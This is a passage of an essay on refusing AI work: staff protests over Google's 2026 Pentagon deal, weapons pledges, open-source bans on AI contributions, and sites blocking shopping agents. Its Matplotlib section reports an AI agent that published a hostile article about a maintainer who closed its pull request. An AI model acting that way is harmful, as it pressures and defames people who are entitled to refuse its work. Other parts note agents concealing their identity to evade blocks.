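By 2026 Google's employees no longer had a weapons ban to appeal to. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google's main AI laboratory, describes trying to stop the company's agreement with the Pentagon by persuading senior colleagues to use their influence.

Turner wrote a 25-page proposal that included language for the contract. He took it to the laboratory's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Turner says they did not address it before Google signed. He also approached Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who co-leads its work on the Gemini models. Turner wrote in Transformer, a publication about AI, that Dean had "enormous leverage" because his departure would be a disaster for Google.

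Dean had already done more than most executives would. He had spoken out against lethal autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, and Turner persuaded him to sign a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon. But Turner does not think Dean used his position to stop Google's own deal.

Hundreds of other employees signed a letter instead, including some 20 directors and vice presidents who did so openly. They told Google that it could be sure of avoiding association with harmful uses only if it would "reject any classified workloads", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The demand was broad because a company can't easily check what a customer does on a classified network, so a promise to exclude particular uses would be hard to verify.

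Google signed the deal in April. Turner learned of it from a group chat, and he says the company never announced it internally. He wrote on X that Google had accepted that it could not veto the government's use of its models, and had agreed to modify safety filters on request (Fortune (2026)).

The company mostly offered reassurance. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, told Bloomberg that managers had encouraged staff to trust the leadership, but that "it's all left very broad". Google has also pointed to the oversight it says it applies to government work (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Hassabis claimed that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replied that Hassabis had helped write the post that removed the weapons ban from those principles (*Why I left Google DeepMind*). The public record supports Turner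 on this point, though he is not a neutral witness to what his colleagues did in private.

Google's staff had less power than in 2018 partly because the Pentagon had more suppliers. Fortune reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies in its agreements for classified networks, so seven would have remained if Google had withdrawn. Anthropic's exclusion had also shown Google what might happen if it refused. The shortage of AI researchers that Belfield had emphasised still gave the staff some power over Google but very little over the Pentagon.

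Turner resigned, and in June a Google director did too, saying management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). In October the BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

Liguori was one of those who left. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI that would route power through the electrical grid more efficiently. She stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which she objected to agents as well as to military contracts. She called it "a terrible idea" to race to deploy agentic AI in today's society.

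The resignations reach the first rung, and none is known to have changed the agreement. They all came after Google had signed, when backing out would have meant breaking a commitment to a powerful customer. A credible threat to resign by the same people in March might have had a better chance, which is presumably why Turner worked so hard to persuade Dean.

### Who kept the autonomous weapons pledge

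Dean and Hassabis had both signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the pledge in July 2018, a month after Google left Maven. More than 160 companies and organisations and about 2,400 individuals signed, promising to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of such weapons. The signatories included DeepMind, as an organisation, and Elon Musk.

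Eight years later their records differ:

- Jeff Dean stayed at Google for more than three months after it signed the Pentagon agreement, then left on 5 August 2026. Turner credits him with honouring the pledge, but admits that no public information connects his departure to the deal (*Why I left Google DeepMind*).
- Demis Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive on the same day and became chairman, as Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported. He did not renounce the pledge.
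- DeepMind builds the Gemini models for a company that, by Turner's account, can't veto what the military does with its AI.
- Musk's company xAI accepted similar terms.

It is not certain that any of them broke the promise. The Pentagon may not have used Gemini or xAI's models in an autonomous weapon, and outsiders can't easily find out what it does on classified networks. It is also debatable whether selling a general-purpose model counts as support. The pledge did not define support or provide for inspections or penalties, so signatories could decide this for themselves.

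The promise was tested mainly among the few signatories who had something the military wanted, and their companies signed contracts. Most of the others probably kept their word without effort, because nobody asked them to build a weapon. As with the SDI pledge, the number of signatures is a poor guide to how much the pledge will hamper its target.

### A letter that refused nothing

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter was not a refusal by the definition used here, because the employees did not promise to stop working, decline any project or leave if the government ignored them.

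Physicists made a similar distinction in the 1980s. While university scientists were signing the SDI pledge, laboratory scientists simply told Congress in a separate letter that "doubts are very much in order" (Physics Today). Such a letter is safer to sign than a boycott pledge, and because the signatories are offering an expert opinion rather than withholding work, it doesn't matter whether they are replaceable. But the government loses nothing by ignoring it. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Musk, signed a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. The laboratories did not pause, though the letter stimulated debate about regulation. Four months is too short a time to judge the effect of *Pacing the Frontier*.

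### Forty-three disputes compared

It is easy to pick single cases that suit an argument. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Yulu Pi and colleagues looked for patterns across a larger group of cases. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and got 296 results. They added cases from news coverage and two earlier academic collections. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidate cases.

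Each case had to involve identifiable people making specific demands of an identifiable company or authority. Manifestos and general online complaints did not count. The researchers added cases until new ones revealed nothing new, ending with 43. One researcher then coded every case, recording who objected, what they objected to, how the target responded and what happened as a result. Two others each checked half the cases. They disagreed with the original coding in 12 cases, mostly because they had found further evidence, and all three resolved those together.

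They identified five factors that influenced the outcomes:

- Harm: whether people had suffered definite harm that they could trace to a particular decision.
- Coalition and visibility: whether the objectors had allies and public attention.
- Costs and alternatives: what the target would lose by giving way, and whether it had something else to use.
- Enforcement: whether a court or regulator could compel a change.
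- Framing: whether the objectors defined the problem in a way that opened a route to change, for example by connecting individual complaints to a wider pattern.

Strength in one factor did not make up for the lack of another. In 2020, the British government used an algorithm to set school-leavers' A-level grades, and it lowered nearly 40% of them. The harm was immediate, students and parents protested, and the government could use teachers' assessments instead. It abandoned the algorithm within days. Opponents of Nimbus also had publicity and allies, but they were objecting partly to harm the technology might do, and Google wanted to keep the contract.

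Formal victories were often slow to take effect or temporary. In Idaho, people with disabilities won a settlement in 2017 over a formula that set their care budgets, but by 2026 the state still had not fully carried out the settlement. In 2019 San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition, but in March 2024 its voters weakened the oversight rules to let police adopt new surveillance tools and seek approval afterwards.

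The study can't show how often protests succeed, because it drew on disputes that had already attracted attention. Its summary of Maven ends with Google's 2018 AI Principles and leaves out the company's decision in 2025 to drop the weapons ban. Anyone who read only that entry would think the protesters had won outright.

The factor that combines costs with alternatives covers two kinds of alternative, which need to be separated when judging refusals. Having many alternatives to the contested practice helps a refuser, while having many alternatives to the refuser weakens the refusal. The British government could easily do what protesters wanted and drop its algorithm because it could use teachers' assessments instead. When Google left Maven, other contractors made it easy for the Pentagon to carry on.

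Suppose the letting agency's screening agent runs on a hosted model whose maker refuses to support automatic rejections. If the agency can easily have its staff make the final decisions, it may accept the limit. If it can switch to another model just as easily, it will probably do that instead, unless using staff costs less or the publicity has frightened it. Refusals should therefore work best where customers have many acceptable alternatives to the refused use but few rival suppliers to turn to. The Pentagon's market for AI in 2026 met neither condition, because Hegseth did not regard a limited licence as acceptable and several companies were ready to supply an unlimited one.

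### What carries over to small developers

The protests at Google and Microsoft relied on thousands of colleagues, internal channels through which workers could find one another, and employers famous enough for newspapers to report the dispute. Most small developers lack these advantages. Organising was still risky. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces for *The Future of Tech Labor* and described retaliation, including dismissals, as increasingly common. Speaking out is more dangerous for the many engineers whose visas depend on their employer. American labour law also generally recognises unions one company at a time, so workers who win a concession at one supplier have no direct say at its competitors. Sum and colleagues recruited partly through an organisers' conference and online group, so their interviewees were probably more committed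 than most of the industry, and less committed workers are unlikely to find organising easier.

Employees of a small company may be more likely than Google's staff to change their employer's decision. In a firm of ten people, two engineers who refuse to build a feature are a fifth of the workforce, and the owner has to deal with them in person. But the customer has less reason to care, because losing a ten-person supplier is usually a smaller problem than losing Google. At Chef, which was between the two in size, staff helped end the contracts but did not stop the agencies from buying similar tools.

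A small company's promises may also be short-lived, because its owner can sell it. Chef's owners sold it within a year of its announcement. A founder who wants a refusal to outlast a sale could write it into contracts with customers, or give a foundation the power to block changes. Google's staff had no comparable protection for the 2018 principles.

Freelancers and volunteer maintainers have no employer to protest against, so the SDI pledge is a closer model for them than Maven. Its signatories were spread across more than 110 departments and decided individually what work to accept. They could refuse work more easily than most freelancers can, since professors could look for other grants and many had tenure. Suppose 1,000 freelancers could build the letting agency's agent, and 990 of them sign a pledge not to. The agency needs only one developer, so it would still get its agent from one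 of the remaining ten, though it might pay more or get someone less capable.

The 990 could do more by explaining what they know, since a list of unfamiliar names would tell a city council little about whether to regulate tenant screening. People who have built screening agents could tell the council how often the agents reject the wrong applicants and why testing fails to reveal it. Parnas gave Congress this kind of evidence about SDI, but he was a respected specialist whose resignation made the newspapers. An unknown developer would find it harder to get a hearing and might need a professional body or a tenants' organisation to present the case.

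## What open-source projects achieve by barring AI agents

Volunteer maintainers run their own projects, so they can refuse a sponsor's money or a stranger's code without persuading a manager or a judge. People were already arguing about what such refusals achieve before AI agents arrived, in a dispute involving the operating system NixOS and an arms company.

### An arms company at a programmers' conference

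NixOS is a version of Linux built around Nix, a tool that installs software the same way on every machine. Anduril, an American maker of military drones, uses Nix, and one of its employees had managed three releases of NixOS by early 2024. In 2023 the company wanted to sponsor NixCon, the project's conference. A participant in an online discussion, *The dire state of NixOS's moderation culture*, who had not been there in person, recalled that the sponsorship fell through because the team filming the talks threatened to withdraw.

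The organisers of a North American conference accepted Anduril as a sponsor for 2024. *An Open Letter*, by NixOS Users Against MIC Sponsorship, asked the NixOS Foundation to declare that it did not want Nix or its events to advertise the arms industry. According to a count in a later forum thread, *SC member @tomberek works for Anduril*, 232 people signed it and two signed a second letter. These numbers are weak evidence of what most users thought, since people who didn't mind the sponsorship had no reason to sign either letter.

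The minutes quoted in *NixCon NA 2024 is getting sponsored by Anduril* record the view that the foundation "doesn't discriminate" and should go along with the local organisers. The organisers did change what sponsors received, announcing in *Should organizations relating to the defense sector being able to sponsor NixOS?* that there would be no promotional videos and no logos on the screens during breaks. Another post in the same thread put the sponsorship at about $5,000, less than some members had personally given the foundation.

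The foundation also wrote a sponsorship policy. Critics replied in *NixOS Foundation Event Sponsorship Policy* that its rules stated only the obvious, so Anduril could sponsor an event again. They also complained that most members of the committee choosing sponsors had a stake in accepting the money and could outvote its one moderator.

If the account of 2023 is right, one film crew achieved more than 232 signatories did at first. A conference can't easily replace a film crew at short notice, whereas the signatories were mostly withholding their approval.

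Eelco Dolstra, who created Nix, left the NixOS Foundation's board in spring 2024. Readers of LWN's *Eelco Dolstra steps down from NixOS Foundation board* (2024) disagreed about how much the arms company Anduril had to do with his departure. One thought the main complaint was his interference with the project's moderators. Another replied that his critics saw the interference and Anduril's money as parts of the same problem. The project then set up a steering council, which barred Anduril from posting job advertisements on the forum. By 2025 a council member was working for Anduril, and the argument started again.

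The objectors probably won the concessions, since the foundation's first instinct was to accept the money. That puts the dispute on the second rung of the ladder of outcomes, with the foundation as the target. Anduril's use of the software did not change, and members were still arguing about it in *Anduril's threat is existential*, where one objector said the company could buy closed-source alternatives but found unpaid labour more profitable. The signatories had asked only for an end to the advertising, so even if the foundation had agreed to everything, Anduril could have kept running Nix under its open-source licence.

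### How many projects ban AI contributions

Most of the newer refusals concern code. Outsiders usually propose changes to an open-source project through pull requests, which a maintainer reads and then merges or closes. Coding agents can produce pull requests in seconds, and some projects have stopped accepting AI-generated ones.

In late November 2026, the website Open Source Says No listed the AI policies of 221 open-source projects, of which 24 banned AI contributions, 191 restricted them and 6 allowed them. Typical restrictions require contributors to disclose their use of AI or to have a person check the work. Chiang (2026) explains in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that the site includes only projects that have at least 5,000 stars on GitHub or are widely used infrastructure, such as a programming language or a major library.

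The catalogue can't show what share of all projects ban AI, because it leaves out most small projects and includes only those with an AI policy. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found AI policies in only 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. If bans made up the same share of those policies as they do of the catalogue, about 13 of the 1,000 repositories would ban AI.

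The catalogue also doesn't show how fast bans are spreading. It listed 22 on 11 November and 30 on 2 December, but a new entry may describe an old rule. Visitors can suggest projects, and OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, was added after somebody submitted it by hand.

The analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 86 large organisations for *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*. The survey found that most formal policies permit AI with conditions, and that outright bans cluster in low-level system software, where reviewers' time is scarcest. The bans listed on Open Source Says No are more varied. At least four of the 22 there on 11 November came from games or game-making tools, which is also Yarn Spinner's field.

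### Reasons for a ban

QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, bans AI-generated code in its rules on code provenance. Contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their changes under the project's licence. The maintainers doubt that anyone can honestly certify this for the output of a model trained on other people's code, so they decline code "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". The catalogue lists no such rule for QEMU's bug reports.

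Servo, a browser engine, forbids content from language models or "other probabilistic tools". Copyright is among its reasons too, along with the burden on reviewers, the danger of subtle security flaws and ethical objections to the technology. In 2025 somebody proposed a narrow exception for code-completion tools, with a label on every AI contribution. Servo's steering committee kept the ban after several weeks of debate, according to thelibre.news' *Should FOSS allow AI contributions?*

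The Zig programming language project goes further and bans using a language model even to translate or polish a message. The maintainers seem to want to deal with a person who understands the change and will take responsibility for it later, since neither copyright nor code quality explains a ban that covers messages.

These bans could end for different reasons. A court ruling on who owns AI-generated code might resolve QEMU's objection, and more reliable models would weaken part of Servo's case, but neither would do much to change Zig's position.

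A maintainer can ban AI-assisted submissions without being hostile to AI. The maintainer of one project on the list, a directory of add-ons for Anthropic's Claude, stopped accepting them because there were too many.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Its maintainers require a human to take part in every code contribution. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, enforced that rule against an agent.

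Shambaugh found a way to make a small operation faster and wrote it up as a task for beginners. He says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that this took longer than making the change himself would have. Maintainers set such tasks so that newcomers can learn how the project works, and he thought the effort was wasted on an agent.

On 10 February an account named MJ Rathbun submitted the change, promising a 36% improvement. Its website identified it as an agent running on OpenClaw. Shambaugh closed the request, explaining that the task was for people. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026) gives the sequence of what followed:

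1. Within about 40 minutes the agent published a blog post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It drew on his record of past contributions and attributed his decision to insecurity.
2. The agent posted a link to the attack under the closed request, telling him to "judge the code, not the coder". Readers gave the comment 245 thumbs down and 7 thumbs up.
3. Later on 11 February it published an apology, and it went on submitting code to other projects.

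About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, usually where people had read its post and not his. Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to him that he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations.

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and claimed not to have told it to write the attack. Shambaugh told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he thought this was more likely than not. The account had been active for 59 hours without a break, so nobody could have been steering it the whole time, but the attack took only an hour or two. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it is trivial to prompt an agent into this kind of behaviour while staying in full control.

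The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "programming god" with strong opinions and encouraged it to stand up for itself, so Shambaugh didn't think it had strayed far from its instructions. He still doesn't know who the operator is, and finding out would probably take subpoenas to GitHub and then to Google.

By March the agent was no longer running. This change in one operator's conduct probably had more to do with the public outcry over the attack than with the closed request. The refusal made no difference to Matplotlib's code, because the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having. OpenClaw's maintainers had not addressed the behaviour by 13 February. Peter Steinberger had announced security measures, such as a minimum account age for people who upload add-ons, but nothing to stop an agent from attacking someone who rejected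 its work.

Shambaugh's refusal may have made it harder for some maintainers to refuse, although supporters of refusals argue that each one makes the next easier. Shambaugh knew what an agent was and had the standing to answer it publicly. A maintainer early in their career might rather merge a doubtful change than risk a hostile article appearing at the top of a search for their name.

### Restrictions beyond single projects

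Some maintainers removed an incentive to send them bad work. The project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had paid more than $100,000 for reports of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019. More than 15% of reports had once been genuine, but the rate fell below 5% in 2025. On 26 January 2026, curl's author announced that the payments would stop at the end of the month, though people can still report flaws without payment.

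curl did not close its pull requests, because they weren't causing the same trouble. Each one has to pass about 200 automated checks before a person spends any time on it. No such checks exist for a security report, which somebody has to read and try to reproduce.

The project behind ESLint, a tool that finds mistakes in JavaScript code, ended its paid contributor programme in November. In *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*, Gooding (2026) links the decision to stricter rules at other projects such as Rust and Godot.

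GitHub made the change that reaches the most projects. By 12 February 2026, maintainers could turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people a project has authorised to change its code. In June GitHub let them limit how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once and reserve issues, the threads where people report problems, for collaborators. In October it added automatic exemptions from the limit for older accounts and for people whose work the project had already merged.

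The table applies these measures to MJ Rathbun's request, although some of them did not exist at the time.

| Measure | Would it have kept the request out? |
|---|---|
| A written ban on AI contributions | Only if a maintainer recognised the sender as an agent |
| Ending payments | No, since the task carried no payment |
| A limit of one open pull request per outsider | No, since the agent needed only one |
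| Pull requests from collaborators only | Yes, along with those of the beginners for whom Shambaugh wrote the task |

GitHub's controls may last, and any project on the site can use them, so they come close to the fourth rung. But contribution bans probably didn't cause them. GitHub explained that "the cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not", which is as much a problem for projects that welcome AI. The controls also apply to both people and agents. They let maintainers limit contributions from strangers, but don't set rules for how those strangers use AI.

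In July, members of Codeberg, a non-profit code host in Germany that Zig uses, voted by 358 to 144 to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, meaning those written largely by AI. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) puts turnout at about half of the active members. The ban extends the refusal from contributions to whole projects, including ones whose maintainers are happy with AI. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) accepted Codeberg's right to decide but argued that a code host should be predictable and reasonably neutral, particularly towards people who already depend on it. Projects that Codeberg turns away can move to GitHub, so the ban mostly affects where they are hosted rather than whether they are written.

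### Maintainers who prefer their own agents

*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes several projects that are closing to outsiders while using more agents internally.

Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests by late June. Vercel set up a team of agents to deal with them. One reproduces a reported bug, another writes a fix and a third reviews it. A person then decides whether to merge the fix. Four weeks later, the agents were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests that Vercel merged and closing 70% to 80% of issues.

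Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, said that a maintainer who has watched one agent fix the same kind of bug many times learns to trust that setup. The maintainer has no such record for a stranger's agent. Grammel suggested that other projects consider running their own agents and "not necessarily trusting the community".

Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request. It turns bug fixes into issues and proposed features into discussions, and its maintainers decide what to do with them. tldraw, the drawing-software company that proposed hiding its tests, also refuses outside pull requests, while its maintainers use agents themselves. Meilisearch, a search engine, has a narrower rule that bans AI-generated material only in "external contributions".

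These projects support using agents, but they object to reviewing work from agents they don't control. Their solution was to deploy their own. Outsiders can still influence the software by reporting bugs or suggesting features, but they can no longer write the code. This restriction affects human beginners as much as agents.

### Telling agents from people

Maintainers enforce a contribution ban by declining to merge the code, and most bans don't require proof that AI wrote it. The game engine Fyrox, for example, rejects any pull request "suspected" of being AI-generated. This spares the maintainer an argument but leaves honest contributors with little defence if they are wrongly suspected.

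Maintainers can't reliably tell whether a contribution came from an AI. Shambaugh said he "totally got lucky", because MJ Rathbun identified itself and didn't write like a person, and he expected the difference in style to fade. In *When the Human Disappears*, Wasser (2026) describes a discussion among 15 maintainers at a Python conference, one of whom had told a contributor that a message looked AI-generated, then learned that the contributor had written it themselves the night before.

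Suppose a maintainer receives 60 changes written by AI and 40 written by people, and correctly guesses which kind each one is four times out of five. She rejects 48 of the AI changes and 8 of the human ones. That leaves 12 AI changes and 32 human ones to review, so more than a quarter of what she reviews still comes from AI. Her ban considerably reduces the volume of AI changes, but a ban like this can't give QEMU the assurance it wants about where its code comes from.

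Agents can also earn trust and then misuse it. Wasser has heard of people setting up accounts that make valid contributions for a while and then do harm. She banned one account herself after it submitted dozens of pull requests within hours. A more patient operator might qualify for GitHub's exemptions for account age and previously merged work.

Chiang also argues that restricting strangers would not have stopped the malicious releases in the xz backdoor and Shai-Hulud worm attacks, because the attackers published them from accounts that projects already trusted. Chiang thinks projects instead need more people to review code and better control over what trusted accounts can do.

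Contribution bans probably work best on people who would rather follow the rules. A contributor who reads the policy may write the code by hand or go elsewhere, and maintainers can close pull requests that obviously break it without a long discussion. Someone who uses AI discreetly and understands the result may never be caught, but also causes less of the trouble that led many projects to adopt a ban.

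Forks also limit what these rules achieve, since anyone who wants AI-written features in QEMU or Zig can add them to a fork. The work of keeping a fork up to date usually deters people, but coding agents now do some of it, as Cloudflare's do for vinext. Most users will still install the official version.

### Agents that only use the software

None of these projects controls agents that use its software without contributing to it. An agent can draw charts with Matplotlib, download videos with yt-dlp or run inside a QEMU virtual machine. yt-dlp's rule "strictly forbids the usage of LLMs, agents, or any other AI tools", but it applies only to contributions.

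Bans could have more effect if the makers of coding agents programmed their agents to check each project's rules before submitting anything. This would change how agents behave across many projects, including those without the time to police AI contributions. But it would depend on a few large vendors, and anyone running an open-source harness such as OpenClaw could remove the check. The check would also affect only what agents send to projects. The developer of the letting agency's screening agent could build it entirely from the code of projects that ban AI contributions without breaking their rules, as long as she didn't send them anything the agent wrote.

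## Whether websites and online services can turn AI agents away

Maintainers who bar agents from contributing can't stop them from using the code. But an agent that shops, books or looks things up needs pages and accounts that belong to others, who can refuse to serve it. United Airlines has done so, and a small shop could publish the same rule. Enforcing the rule is harder than publishing it if the company behind the agent wants to ignore it.

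### Crawlers and agents

Automated visitors come to a website for different reasons. A training crawler copies pages to train AI models. A search crawler indexes them so that an AI search engine can cite them later. A user-request fetcher reads a single page because someone has just asked an assistant about it. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi et al., 2026) explains that the large AI companies now give each kind its own name. OpenAI's are GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. A browser agent also clicks and types, often inside a customer's account.

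Much of the research on refusals concerns training crawlers, and its results don't automatically apply to agents. Publishers resent training crawlers because they copy a lot of content and send back few readers. According to Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, in June 2025 Anthropic crawled about 73,000 pages for every visitor it referred to a site, compared with about 14 for Google (*Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking*). An agent sent to buy shoes, by contrast, brings the site a customer. It is also harder to recognise, because it may work from the customer's own computer.

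The table lists six ways to refuse, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Means | What a small site can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Request in robots.txt | Write one in minutes at no cost | Visitors willing to obey it |
| Terms of service | Ban agents and close the accounts of customers who use them | A court, if closing accounts is not enough |
| Identifying agents | Recognise agents that give their names | Agent makers that cooperate, and a shared registry or signature system |
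| Blocking | Refuse visitors it already recognises | A network provider that compares traffic across many sites |
| Charging | Sell access through accounts with a meter | A way to close the free route |
| Lawsuit | Send a warning letter | Money for lawyers, possibly for years |

### Requests that visitors can ignore

A robots.txt file is a short text file at a standard address on a website. It lists the parts of the site that automated programs, either all of them or particular ones identified by name, should stay out of. A compliant program reads the file first and follows the rules that apply to it, but the file can't block a program that ignores them. RFC 9309, the standard for these files, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

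Mehri and colleagues found that young software companies rarely make such requests. They drew a random sample of 600 business-software and financial-technology companies from the directory of Y Combinator, a startup investor, and read their robots.txt files on 7 October 2026. Of the 569 sites with a usable result, 467 (82%) named no AI crawler. Eighteen (3.2%) blocked at least one training crawler, and five (0.9%) blocked a user-request fetcher. These companies want people to find them, and their pages are mostly marketing and documentation, so newspapers and shops may behave differently. But if many small software vendors objected to agents, more than five of the 569 sites would probably have used the easiest way to refuse them.

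Amazon had already requested that GPTBot stay off its site, and in November 2025 it extended the request to ChatGPT-User, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* noted that the request is not legally binding.

A controlled study, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), measured how often bots obey a site's robots.txt file. It tested increasingly strict rules, from a request to wait between pages to a ban on the whole site. Under the total ban, an obedient bot should fetch only robots.txt, so the study scored each bot by the share of its requests that went to that file. Bots obeyed less as the rules became stricter. Crawlers for search-engine marketing complied most, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, though individual bots varied widely.

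AI assistants therefore behaved better than their reputation suggested. However, the study covered bots that identify themselves, which are presumably more likely than others to follow rules. It also doesn't show how browser agents behave, since an agent that works through a person's own browser may never check the file.

Terms of service are stronger than robots.txt because a customer who accepts them makes a contract with the site, and the site can close the customer's account for breaking it. They are much weaker against someone who browses without an account, because that person may not have agreed to them.

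### Identifying and blocking agents

A site can't block an agent it doesn't recognise, and few agents were easy to recognise at the end of 2025. Cloudflare has since introduced BotBase, a public database of known bots and agents, according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*. Developers who don't want sites to recognise their agents have little reason to help anyone list them.

Small sites have gained most from the tools that network providers offer. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, according to *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults*. On 1 July 2026 it gave all its customers, including those on free plans, separate controls for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents. Customers can allow each kind, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with adverts.

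In *Your site, your rules* (2026), Cloudflare also announced new defaults for sites joining its network from 15 September. It would block agents and training crawlers on pages with adverts unless the owner chose otherwise. This default could affect many owners who never make a decision about agents. Cloudflare explained that an advert signals that the owner wanted a person to see the page. Protecting advertising income seems a sufficient reason for the change, so the change is weak evidence that earlier refusals by small sites had an effect.

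Blocking can also exclude visitors the owner wants. Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* warns that the company's settings for blocking training crawlers also block crawlers that collect pages for both training and search. A shop that only wanted to keep its text out of a model could become harder to find through search.

For *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) tested 555 sites on 30 September 2026 to learn how often merchants turn agents away. They chose merchants that two large payment processors publicly name as clients. They visited each site with a simple program that downloads pages and with an automated browser, both of which openly identified themselves.

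Neither visitor could read the home page at 105 sites (18.9%). The share was 8% among sports and venue sites, 29% among retailers and 43% among travel sites, though the sample included only 35 travel sites. Some of these failures were technical errors, but 76 sites turned both visitors away with a refusal, a test to check for a human visitor or an error status, and another 43 turned away one of them. Only four sites used robots.txt to put the home page off limits to them, so blocking affected far more visits than robots.txt did.

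Much of this blocking depends on a few suppliers. The researchers could identify a bot-management service at 91 of the 119 sites that turned away at least one visitor, and a single service accounted for 61. Many of the merchants may never have made a decision about shopping agents, because a service they bought to stop fraud or price scraping may turn away any program it doesn't recognize. In that case, agents are blocked even though the merchant hasn't publicly decided to refuse them.

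Blocking may also work less well against agents that don't identify themselves than the results suggest. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined four large merchants more closely, and three refused the visitors that identified themselves openly. An AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, could read all three sites. Four merchants are too few to estimate how often this happens. But if blocks mostly stop agents that identify themselves, developers have a reason to make their agents less open about what they are.

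### Charging agents for access

A service can also admit agents and bill for them. In February 2026 The Information reported on a call between investors and the customer-management company HubSpot. An analyst asked how HubSpot would respond to clients whose agents pull their data out of its software and analyse it with another company's AI. Its chief executive, Yamini Rangan, replied, "We will monitor it, we will meter it and we will monetize it," and added that the platform was open but "not a free data pipeline".

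HubSpot has a good chance of making customers pay because their records are already in its software, and moving them elsewhere takes work. A small vendor can also give each customer an access key and charge for every request made through its official connection. If a booking service charges one cent a request and an agent needs 200 requests to arrange a group trip, the bill is $2. But an agent could do the same job for free by using the customer's ordinary login and clicking through the website. Customers will pay only if the official connection works better or the service can block the free alternative.

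A vendor that can collect the charge may influence how people use agents without turning the agents away. An agent that checked for an available table every minute would make 1,440 requests a day and cost its user $14.40, so most people would tell it to check less often.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal test of whether a site can exclude a customer's agent involves Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next step.

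Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents could not use its store. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon introduced a technical block in August 2025 that held for less than a day. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) sent a *Demand to Cease and Desist* that accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Amazon described Perplexity's conduct as trespass carried out with code.

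Perplexity replied that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, if a customer may log in and buy a kettle, software acting on her instructions may do so too. Amazon argued that agents should identify themselves to the businesses they deal with, as delivery apps and travel agencies do, and should accept a refusal.

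A customer can send a friend to shop for her, but she can't oblige the shop to let him in. But shops don't normally choose which browser their customers use, and Comet is a browser. Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep rival agents out, since it has its own shopping assistant and earns money from adverts that an agent may never show to a person.

In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity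 AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the injunction. Judge Milan Smith (2026), writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned as follows:

1. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and a piece of software is a tool, not a person.
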